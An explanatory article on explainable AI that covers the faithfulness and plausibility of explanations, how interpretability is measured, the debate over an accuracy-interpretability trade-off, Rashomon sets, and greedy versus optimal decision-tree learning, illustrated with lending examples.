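# Accuracy, Interpretability and Faithfulness in Explainable AI: Decision Trees and Attention

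## What accuracy, interpretability and faithfulness mean

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of machine learning that develops ways for people to understand why a model makes its predictions. Developers can build a model simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree, or keep a model that nobody can read and produce an explanation of it afterwards. Demand for both grew in the 2010s, when software that informed criminal sentences and credit decisions raised public concern about racial and other bias. US law adds to this demand by requiring lenders to state their "principal reasons" for turning down a loan application. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the law requires those reasons to match the real basis of the model's decision.

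The field has no settled vocabulary. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) compares the definitions in 13 earlier works. Some treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while others distinguish them. In one of these, Cynthia Rudin uses "interpretable" for models with a constrained, readable form and "explainable" for the practice of fitting a second model to explain an unreadable one.

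### Prediction and how to score it

Most of the models discussed here do supervised prediction. For example, a lender may have a table in which each row describes one past loan. Some columns, called features, hold facts such as the borrower's income, debts and missed payments. Another column, the label, records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as well as possible, and the model then predicts outcomes for new applicants. Records like these, in which every column means something by itself, are called tabular data. Images, sound and text are different, because a single pixel or word means little by itself.

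A model can memorise its training records and still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore divide the records at random, train the model on one part and measure its performance on the rest, the test data. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that this test does not show how the model will perform if conditions change after training. For example, borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which raises their credit score without making them more likely to repay.

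Four scores appear repeatedly in the research. Suppose the test data contain 100 loans, 10 of which defaulted. A model predicts that 12 of the loans will default, and 6 of those do.

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of predictions that are right | 6 defaults and 84 repaid loans: 90 of 100, or 0.90 |
| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged loans that defaulted) and recall (the share of defaults that the model flagged) | Precision 6/12 and recall 6/10 give 0.55 |
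| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | The chance that a random defaulted loan has a higher predicted risk than a random repaid one; guessing gives 0.5 | The right order in 720 of the 900 possible pairs gives 0.80 |
| Loss | The penalty that training tries to make small, often minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome | A predicted default risk of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the borrower defaults and 2.30 if the borrower repays |

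A model that flags nobody would also have an accuracy of 0.90, because 90 of the 100 borrowers repaid, but its F1 would be zero. Accuracy alone is a poor guide when one outcome is rare. A test sample with many obvious cases can inflate AUC, as happened in an example from fertility medicine that Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Researchers also use "accuracy" loosely to mean predictive performance on any of these scores.

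### One refusal, explained two ways

Suppose a lender uses a small decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether the applicant has missed two or more payments in the past year. If so, the lender refuses the loan. If not, the second question is whether the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income. If they do, the lender refuses; otherwise it approves. An applicant with one missed payment and debts at 45% of income is refused at the second question. Her refusal letter gives the reason as debts above 40% of income, which is the exact test the tree applied. She can check it, and she can work out that she would have been approved with debts at 39%. The tree is an inherently interpretable model, meaning that its working is simple enough for a person to read, so the model is its own explanation. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring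 company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. For tabular data, these constraints usually include sparsity, meaning that the model uses few features. Sparsity would make little sense for photographs, since a model that relied on a handful of pixels would be no easier to understand.

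Suppose the lender switches to a neural network that combines 200 features through many thousands of multiplications. This is a black-box model, meaning its computation is too complex for a person to follow, even with full access to it. To write the letter, the lender runs a separate method on the trained network. The method repeatedly makes slight alterations to the applicant's details, records how the predicted risk changes, and lists the features that changed it most. The letter again gives high debts as the reason. This is a post-hoc explanation, one that a separate method produces after training. Even if the wording matches the tree's letter exactly, the stated reason is now an estimate about the network and can be wrong.

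### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish the two, because an explanation can have either without the other.

Suppose the network's output for this applicant depends on the hour she submitted the form, because of a coincidence in the training records. Changing the submission time from 3 a.m. to noon turns the refusal into an approval, but halving her debts makes no difference. A letter that gives high debts as the reason is unfaithful, even though it is plausible and any loan officer would accept it. A letter that gives the hour is faithful, but most readers would take it for a clerical error.

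The letter about debts is the more dangerous of the two because nobody has reason to question it. Wall and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a case in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They took the records of 20,000 candidates for the US bar exam and built a model that used only race and gender. Their explanations presented correct data on every feature in the records, which implied that the model used them all and led people to support it without justification.

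Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of themselves, observes that a model can give a wrong answer and still explain faithfully how it got there. Such an explanation is useful to an applicant who was unfairly refused, because it shows her what to contest.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge faithfulness by inspection would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlights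 would be unrelated to the model's computation.

Researchers therefore test the model itself, for example by deleting the features that an explanation identifies and checking whether the output changes. These tests are indirect and rest on different assumptions, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three existing measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. An explanation simpler than its model loses information and must differ from the model somewhere, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

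Some explanations are simple models that imitate the black box. The fidelity of an imitation is the share of cases in which it gives the same prediction as the original. An imitation with high fidelity can still base its predictions on different factors. The standard example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica found race to be important in an approximation of COMPAS and wrongly inferred that it was important in COMPAS itself. They add that it remains unclear how much COMPAS depends on race, because its formula is secret.

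### How studies measure interpretability

Lipton distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent. Simulatability means that a person could work through every calculation from the inputs and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning, like a question about blood pressure in a decision tree. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, for example, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution.

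None of these is a reliable guide on its own. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, so a deep tree or a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Decomposability can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age or weak immunity. And a proof about training doesn't help a rejected applicant trace the decision through ten thousand weights.

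In practice, most comparisons of interpretability rely on counts. For a tree, the usual count is the number of leaves, the end points where it gives a prediction. For a linear model, it is the number of features. For a neural network, it can be the size of a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a given behaviour. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, using tree size and sparsity as measures of interpretability. It did not rank trees against linear models for interpretability, because no objective scale covers both.

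Counting a model's parts doesn't show whether those parts make sense. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a circuit with nine connections that picks the right closing quotation mark in Python code. They still call circuit size a proxy for interpretability, and they spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits working out what it did. A count of the whole model can also misrepresent the work needed for a single prediction. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations behind individual predictions. In one tree, an input that ended five levels down took 17 operations, and one that ended ten levels down took 32.

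The alternative is to test people, but *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that the field has no agreed protocol for doing so. Slack and colleagues asked 930 people to compute a model's yes-or-no output by hand. Of these, 717 got a decision tree right, 592 a logistic regression, and 556 a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. About 465 would have been right by guessing. When the researchers changed the input slightly and asked for the new output, 719 succeeded with the tree but only 499 with the network, no better than chance. The data were synthetic and had at most five features, so the result favours small trees but does not settle the question for large ones.

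Being able to predict a model's output is different from using the model well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people New York apartments with a model's price predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its output, yet they followed its predictions no more closely, even though doing so would have improved their own estimates. When the model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high, participants who could see the weights corrected the price less than those who could not. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out the odd layout, and this difference essentially disappeared, so seeing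 the weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

People can also predict a model's output without knowing the reason for it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. Highlights were meant to show the part of each curve that decided its class, but their correctness varied. Participants were right 69.0% of the time when the highlights were fully correct, 62.5% when they were 85% correct, 54.4% at 70%, and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two figures was too uncertain to count as a real drop. Even with fully correct highlights, which are faithful explanations, only 14 of 51 participants could name the pattern that decided the class.

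### The two costs

A readable model may predict less accurately than one that is hard to read. The accuracy gap is the difference in performance on unseen data between the best readable model and the best model overall on the same task. *Pilot selection in the era of Virtual reality* (2025) gives a small example in which models had to tell novice pilots from experts by their eye movements and handling of the controls. The best model, with an accuracy of 0.9333, was a support vector machine, a method whose dividing line between two classes is often hard to put into words. A decision tree with five features reached 0.8889, a difference of 0.0444, which would amount to two people in a test set of 45. The measured gap also depends on how hard the researchers looked for a good readable model, since a single tree may not be the best one available.

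Researchers disagree about whether such gaps are the rule. Rudin and colleagues say that no scientific evidence shows a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though they grant that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy. Lipton, by contrast, worried that a transparent model might win doctors' trust in the short term but hold back better care in the long term.

Keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation avoids the gap, since the predictions don't change. But the explanation may be wrong, and measures of predictive performance would not reveal the error. The lender's network has the same accuracy, F1 and AUC whether its letters give the debts or the hour as the reason. A readable model avoids this problem only if the part people read produces the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should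 be tested like any other. Their example is attention, a component of neural networks whose weights many researchers had treated as explanations until experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

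## Why a readable model can lose accuracy, and when it need not

A lender that accepts only decision trees with at most eight leaves rules out every larger tree, one of which might predict better. Statistical learning theory separates a model's error into parts, and whether the limit reduces accuracy on new applicants depends on how it changes each part.

### Three parts of test error

Suppose the lender measures error as the share of new applicants for whom a model predicts the wrong outcome. Some of that error is noise. Of two applicants with identical records, one may repay and the other default, so even the best possible use of the recorded features will sometimes be wrong. Approximation error is the extra error of the best model that the limit allows, here the best tree with eight leaves. Estimation error arises because the lender has only a sample of past loans, and the tree that fits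 the sample best is usually not the one that would do best on new applicants. The three add up:

test error = noise + approximation error + estimation error

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) defines the sum of the last two as the excess error, the amount by which a model falls short of the best possible one. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, applied a similar decomposition to readable models, counting noise as part of the approximation error. They modelled the demand for interpretability without defining the term. In their setup, someone marks certain models as interpretable before training, and the training procedure picks the marked model that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

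Requiring a model to be readable restricts the choice to a subset of all the models. The best model in a subset cannot beat the best model overall, so the restriction never reduces approximation error. For the same reason, it cannot lower the minimum training error. It can, however, reduce estimation error. A larger class of models is more likely to contain strong ones, but it also makes training more likely to pick a poor model that happened to do well on the sample, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains. Test error can therefore rise, fall or stay the same.

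The amount of data often decides which. The standard upper bound on estimation error is roughly proportional to √(d/m), where m is the number of training cases and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in the class can label in every possible way. A hundred times as much data cuts the bound to about a tenth. Estimation error shrinks at that rate in this invented example:

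| Model and training data | Noise | Approximation error | Estimation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree, 500 loans | 20% | 3% | 1% | 24% |
| Large network, 500 loans | 20% | 0.5% | 6% | 26.5% |
| Small tree, 50,000 loans | 20% | 3% | 0.1% | 23.1% |
| Large network, 50,000 loans | 20% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 21.1% |

With 500 loans the small tree is more accurate, and with 50,000 the network is.

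The bound describes the worst case, and a large model can do much better. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cite theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often generalise well even when they have more parameters than training cases. When they do, limiting complexity can remove little estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues write that when a class contains a model with almost no error, the bound can shrink as 1/m instead of 1/√m. On a task without noise, a black box that can fit the data almost perfectly may therefore also have lower estimation error than a readable model, despite its size.

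All this assumes that training finds the best-fitting model it is allowed to use. If it does not, the model loses further accuracy. This loss is called optimisation error, and requiring a readable form can increase it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three conditions joined by "or", each of which is a list of yes-or-no facts joined by "and". People can read such a rule, but no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good one unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different. An efficient algorithm can find an equivalent rule in another form, which joins many three-way "or" statements with "and". With 10 features there are 8,000 possible statements of this kind, and the resulting rule may be too long to read.

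The lender cannot use the theory to decide in advance how simple a model to demand. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the theory bounds estimation error but leaves approximation error to informal judgement. That judgement depends partly on knowledge of the domain, according to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

### A diagonal boundary

A small geometric example shows how much such knowledge can matter. Points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1. Each point has two features, its horizontal position x1 and its vertical position x2. Its label is "yes" if x1 + x2 exceeds 1, so the boundary between the labels is a diagonal line. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it can cut the square only vertically or horizontally.

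With two leaves, the tree can do no better than cut the square in half and predict "yes" on one side. It is then wrong in two triangles, each covering an eighth of the square, so its error is 25%. With more leaves, it can build a staircase along the diagonal. For an even number of leaves L, it can divide the square into L/2 equal vertical strips and cut each strip horizontally at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. Each leaf then misclassifies one triangle with two sides of length 1/L and an area of 1/(2L²). Together, the L triangles cover 1/(2L) of the square, so the error is 12.5% with 4 leaves and 3.1% with 16.

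No other arrangement of L leaves has a lower error. The leaves divide the diagonal into pieces whose widths add up to 1, and a leaf containing a piece of width w has an error of at least w²/2. The total is smallest when all the pieces are equally wide, which gives 1/(2L) again. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many leaves, and reducing it to 1% takes 50.

This is all approximation error, because the two features determine the label exactly and there is no shortage of data. Adding a column containing x1 + x2 removes the error, since a tree with two leaves is then always right. The lending tree described earlier benefited from a similar column, which gave debts as a share of income. With debts and income in separate columns, it would have needed a staircase of splits to approximate the same line.

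Label noise shrinks the differences in accuracy between trees. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, a model that was wrong on a share e of the original labels is wrong on a share 0.3 + 0.4e of the new ones.

| Tree | Error with exact labels | Error with 30% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 leaves | 25% | 40% |
| 4 leaves | 12.5% | 35% |
| 16 leaves | 3.1% | 31.3% |
| One split on x1 + x2 | 0% | 30% |

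The four-leaf tree has not improved, but its gap to the exact rule has narrowed from 12.5 points to 5 because the exact rule lost more accuracy.

### When many models are almost equally good

In real problems nobody knows the true boundary, so a lender cannot calculate the approximation error of small trees. One line of research tries to infer that a simple, accurate model exists before anyone has found one. It starts from the observation that, for many datasets, a large number of different models predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

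For a given dataset, class of models and margin θ, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose training loss is at most θ above the lowest. If the loss is the share of wrong predictions and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best training accuracy. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that when a large set of models is near the best in accuracy, the set probably contains a simple one. Suppose 1% of a class of 100,000 models are near the best. If the simple models are scattered evenly among the complex ones, they can be treated as a random draw from the class, and a draw of 526 will contain at least one near-best model with a probability above 99%. If only 0.1% are near the best, the draw has to contain about 5,000 models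 to reach a similar probability.

Simple models are not a random sample, as the three researchers acknowledge, so another of their theorems replaces the random draw with two assumptions. The first is that every near-best complex model has a simple model close to it, and the second is that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its loss. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold many separate neighbourhoods, each neighbourhood contains a simple model that is also near-best. The argument needs both assumptions because without the first, simple models might all be far from the good ones, and without the second, a simple model close to a good one might still have a much higher loss.

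The diagonal boundary shows how the argument can fail. Among trees with up to 16 leaves, the best misclassifies 3.1% of cases, so with a margin of one percentage point the set contains every such tree that misclassifies at most 4.1%. There are infinitely many of these, because shifting the cuts very slightly hardly changes the error. But they all have at least 13 leaves, because smaller trees cannot approximate the diagonal closely enough, and a tree with 12 leaves misclassifies at least 4.2%.

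Semenova, Rudin and Parr also tested the idea on 38 public datasets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling trees of depth seven, and compared five standard algorithms ranging from logistic regression to random forests, which combine many trees. Wherever the ratio was large, all five performed within about five points of one another. Some datasets with small ratios also gave similar results across the algorithms, so similar scores suggest that a search for a readable model may succeed, but they do not prove that the ratio is large.

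Two features of this experiment limit what it can support. First, a "large" ratio was around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, or one tree in 10³⁹. For the random-draw argument to work at that ratio, there would have to be more than 10³⁹ simple models, but 20 yes-or-no features allow only about 2 × 10¹¹ full trees of depth three. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that simple models lie close to good complex ones, which nobody can easily check for most combinations of model and dataset. Second, the margin was five points, which is wide enough to include differences that matter. The tree that sorted novice pilots from experts scored 4.4 points below the best model and would have fallen within such a margin.

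Why should so many datasets have large Rashomon sets? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose that noise in the labels is a cause, and they trace its effect in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case. A model that is wrong on 5% of cases has a loss variance of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. If chance reverses 20% of the labels, it is wrong on 23%, and the variance rises to about 0.18.
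2. Higher variance makes the training score a less reliable guide to performance on new cases.
3. Analysts notice the difference when they check models on held-out data, and they switch to a simpler class. In experiments on four datasets, the tree depth that did best in such checks fell as the researchers added noise.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of models is near the best. The researchers proved this for trees under certain assumptions and observed it for trees and linear models across 19 datasets.

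Noise can also increase the number of near-best trees when the class of models stays the same. The researchers reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and found that the number of near-best trees of depth four rose on average. The diagonal example shows the same effect. With 30% of the labels reversed, the best 16-leaf tree has an error rate of 31.3%, and a tree needs only 9 leaves to come within one percentage point of it, compared with 13 before the labels were reversed.

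In the fourth step, "near the best" means near the best model in the simpler class, so a high ratio does not show that the class matches more complex ones. The evidence that it does comes from the third step, in which the analyst finds that the simpler class does better on held-out data. A larger sample also gives the analyst less reason to simplify, because it shrinks the bound behind the second step. Semenova, Chen and colleagues say that the link between noise and larger sets rests mostly on experiments.

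### The dispute over the trade-off

Breiman used the Rashomon effect to criticise statisticians who treated one well-fitting model as the truth about nature. He did not conclude that a simple model would usually be among the good ones. In his 2001 essay he wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He had helped to develop CART, the standard 1984 algorithm for building decision trees, and later invented random forests. He rated trees A+ on interpretability and B on prediction.

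Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman's B for prediction applied to CART, not to trees in general. CART greedily takes the split that looks best at each step and never revises earlier ones, so it can miss a better tree of the same size. In the terms used above, Breiman mistook optimisation error for approximation error. His other readable models were linear, which forces predicted risk to change with age at a constant rate, whereas the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A model that adds up one curve per feature can follow that pattern, which lowers approximation error, and still be short enough to read on one sheet of paper.

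Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), gave contrary evidence in a published comment on Breiman's essay. His models performed equally well on test data with anywhere from 27 to 36 features, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this an exception, while Rudin calls it the norm. Settling that disagreement requires measured comparisons across many tasks, not just one company's data.

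In 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The announcement included a now well-known chart of a general trade-off between performance and explainability, with deep learning at the high-performance, low-explainability end and decision trees at the other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also doubts that comparing CART with modern deep learning would be fair. The theory supports her on the main point, because no fixed ranking of model types can hold for every dataset. In the invented loan example, the tree and the network swap ranks when the sample grows. However, DARPA presented the chart as notional and wanted researchers to make models more explainable while keeping their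 performance high.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Dziugaite and colleagues agree, since their analysis allows a readable model to be less accurate, equally accurate or more accurate. Rudin finds that complex and simple classifiers often perform similarly after preprocessing, but she limits this claim to structured data with meaningful features. Meaningful features reduce approximation error, as the column for x1 + x2 did.

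Rudin adds that readable models can help people improve the data. She worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using typed repair notes and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the dataset, algorithms differed by at most 1%. Power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct errors and rebuild the features, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm. This is a good reason to start with a readable model. It is weaker evidence for keeping one as the final model, because a black box could also be trained on the corrected data. However, Rudin reports that the most accurate models her team found were sparse ones.

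Rudin's 2025 paper makes a stronger claim, that the trade-off does not exist when outcomes are noisy. She contrasts noisy problems, such as predicting crime or illness, with image recognition and language, where the input determines the label and, she accepts, very complex networks dominate. The diagonal example does not fit this division. A single split on the sum has no error when the labels are exact, so a task without noise may not need a complex model. Noise does not guarantee that a simple model is accurate enough either, since the four-leaf tree still loses 5 points with 30% of the labels reversed. Both results depend on a condition in Rudin's own argument, that simple models can represent complex ones well enough.

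Crook and colleagues doubt that the condition holds everywhere. People easily recognise objects in photographs but cannot specify the features a small model would need to do the same from pixels, and decades of attempts with handcrafted features fell short of what deep learning later achieved. They also object that nobody has shown that Rashomon sets are generally large, or that large ones contain simple models. The theorems that simple models exist are only a partial answer, because their assumptions are hard to verify for a given dataset.

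Whether a trade-off exists also depends on how much accuracy counts as enough. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) locates the trade-off in cases where no interpretable model is among the accurate ones, so its existence depends on the margin, meaning how much accuracy a model can lose and still count as accurate. With exact labels, an eight-leaf staircase misclassifies 6.25% of cases. It is among the accurate 16-leaf trees if the lender tolerates a loss of five points, but not if it tolerates only one. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that a genuine trade-off requires two aims that cannot both be met and a hard choice between them. They think that developers who specify a model's purpose and setting well can often find a model that meets both aims, or a clearly better option, without appealing to moral values. Specifying the purpose would include fixing the margin. But a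 lender that gains from accuracy and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal may want different margins, and statistics alone cannot determine which to use.

Finding an accurate, readable model can take time, even when one exists. Crook and colleagues therefore include development time in the trade-off. On some tasks, they argue, better performance means less explainability if development time is fixed, but more time may improve both. For a fair comparison, they ask that researchers put as much effort into explaining a black box as others put into building a readable model. They also point out that finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Rudin reports that current programs nonetheless find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

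## How decision trees are learned and what a size limit costs

Researchers can test Rudin's reply to Breiman by finding the best tree of each size and comparing it with the tree CART builds. Any accuracy the best small tree still lacks is what they give up to keep the tree readable. The first programs to find these optimal trees handled a few hundred records, while current ones handle hundreds of thousands if the tree is small.

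### How a tree predicts

A tree's first question is its root. The answers for each record lead from the root to a leaf, which predicts the most common label among the training records that ended there. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path from the root to a leaf. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, or 8 at depth three, 16 at four and 32 at five. A tree always has one more leaf than questions. The lending tree described earlier has three leaves and a depth of two.

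Most trees compare one feature with a threshold at each step, for example by checking whether income is below $30,000. The learner only has to try thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the training data, because every threshold in the same gap splits the training records the same way. A column with 10,000 different incomes therefore has 9,999 thresholds to try.

### Growing a tree greedily

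CART and C4.5, which Ross Quinlan published in 1993, build a tree from the root down. At each node, the algorithm scores every available question, picks the best one, splits the records by their answers and repeats the process on each part.

The score measures how mixed the labels are in each part. C4.5 uses entropy. If a share p of the loans in a group defaulted, the entropy of the group is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

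Entropy is 0 when all the loans have the same outcome and 1 when half of them defaulted. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two parts, weighted by their size.

Suppose a lender has 80 past loans, 20 of which defaulted, so the entropy is H(0.25) = 0.811. Splitting the loans by whether the borrower had missed a payment gives one group of 40 with 20 defaults and another of 40 with none. Their entropies are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so the gain is 0.311. Splitting by whether debts exceeded 40% of income also gives two groups of 40, with 14 defaults in one and 6 in the other. Their entropies are 0.934 and 0.610, which average 0.772, so the gain is only 0.039. The algorithm therefore splits on missed payments first. CART usually scores splits by Gini impurity, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², and would make the same choice.

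Although the lender wants accurate predictions, greedy learners have to optimise a substitute for accuracy, because counting errors can miss a useful split. A single leaf that predicts repayment for everyone is wrong on 20 loans, and so is the tree after either split. By error count, both splits are worthless, even though one of them isolates 40 safe borrowers. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to the shape of the scores. Entropy and Gini impurity are strictly concave, meaning their curves bend downwards everywhere, so any split that changes the proportions lowers the average score. The error count falls only if the two parts end up with different majorities.

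A greedy learner with no stopping rule splits until every leaf is pure, and by then it has fitted the noise in the training data. CART grows a large tree and then prunes it, adding a penalty for each leaf. The user can set the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data to see which setting predicts it best. C4.5 instead assumes that a leaf's true error rate is near the top of a confidence interval. At its default setting, it estimates an error rate of 21% for a leaf with 6 records and no errors, but 1.4% for a leaf with 100 records and no errors, so it is more likely to prune small leaves.

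### When every first question looks useless

The standard example of greedy failure is exclusive-or data, which Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) use in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* to explain the value of looking ahead. Each record has two yes-or-no features, A and B, and its label is "yes" if exactly one of them is true. The four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either feature leaves two groups that are each half "yes" and half "no", so the entropy stays at 1 and the gain is zero. A learner that requires some gain before it splits will stop at a single leaf and be wrong half the time, even though a tree that splits on A and then splits both branches on B is always right.

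One way to compare trees of different sizes is to add a charge for each leaf to the error:

objective = error + λ × number of leaves

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf improves a tree's score only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. The best trees of each size have the following scores.

| Leaves | Error | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
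| 4 | 0 | 0.04 |

The first split makes the objective slightly worse, so a method that accepts only immediate improvements never reaches the four-leaf tree.

In a real sample, chance would keep the gains from being exactly zero, which can also do harm. If the table also had 20 irrelevant columns, one of them would probably look slightly better than A or B, and CART would split on it first. CART might still separate the labels eventually, but with a larger tree. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, proved that for some datasets a greedy tree does barely better than guessing, while a limited lookahead gives almost perfect accuracy at the same depth. They constructed those datasets for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show how much greedy learning loses in practice.

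### Finding the best tree

An optimal tree has the lowest objective on the training data among all trees within a size limit. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding one is NP-hard, and a small example shows why. Suppose the data contain one repaid loan with no warning signs and many defaulted loans, each with at least one sign from a long list, and each question in the tree tests for one sign. The answer for the repaid loan is "no" at every question on the path to its leaf. In a tree without errors, every defaulted loan must have at least one of the signs tested on that path, or it would end in the same leaf. The smallest error-free tree therefore tests the smallest set of signs such that every defaulted loan has at least one. Finding that set is the set cover problem, which is also NP-hard.

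Finding an optimal tree gets harder with the size of the tree more than with the number of records. *Provably optimal decision trees with arbitrary splitting rules in polynomial time* (He and Little, 2025) gives an algorithm whose running time is at worst proportional to K! × N × Mᴷ, where K is the number of splits, N the number of records and M the number of possible questions. For a fixed K this is polynomial but not necessarily fast, since Mᴷ alone is 10¹⁴ with seven splits and 100 questions.

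Practical programs save most of this work through dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the stored solutions of smaller ones. Once a question has divided the records, the best subtree for one part does not depend on the other part. The fewest errors that a tree of depth d can make on a set of records S is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

- the errors of a single leaf on S;
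- the lowest value, over all questions, of best(S_yes, d − 1) + best(S_no, d − 1), where S_yes and S_no are the records that answer yes and no, and "best" is the fewest errors possible at the remaining depth.

Many sequences of questions lead to the same group. Borrowers with a missed payment and no mortgage are the same people whichever question came first, so the program can solve that group once and store the answer. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are 940,800 ordered sequences of three questions and answers, but they produce at most 156,800 different groups. Reusing stored answers is sound for the objective above because the best subtree depends only on the records that reach it and the remaining depth, although He and Little call the reuse incorrect for yes-or-no features. They also object that the stored answers take up too much memory, which is a real constraint for deeper trees.

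Upper and lower bounds save more time by ruling out trees before the program builds them. The upper bound for a group is the score of the best subtree found so far, and the lower bound is a score that no subtree can beat. Suppose there are 1,000 loans, λ is 0.01, and one group contains 8 defaults among many repaid loans. As a single leaf, the group adds 0.008 + 0.01 = 0.018 to the objective. Splitting it would create at least two leaves, which add 0.02 even if they make no errors, so the program can leave the group as it is without trying any questions. The program can also rule out one question by comparing it with another. If the lower bounds of the two parts that one question creates add up to more than the upper bounds of the two parts that another creates, the first question can't be the best choice, and the program discards every tree that begins with it.

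Neighbouring thresholds allow a similar shortcut. If raising the income threshold moves five loans to the other side, the number of errors in the best tree that starts with that threshold can change by at most five. Suppose the best tree so far makes 100 errors, and the best one that starts at $30,000 makes 130. Thresholds that move 30 loans or fewer will still lead to at least 100 errors, so the program skips them.

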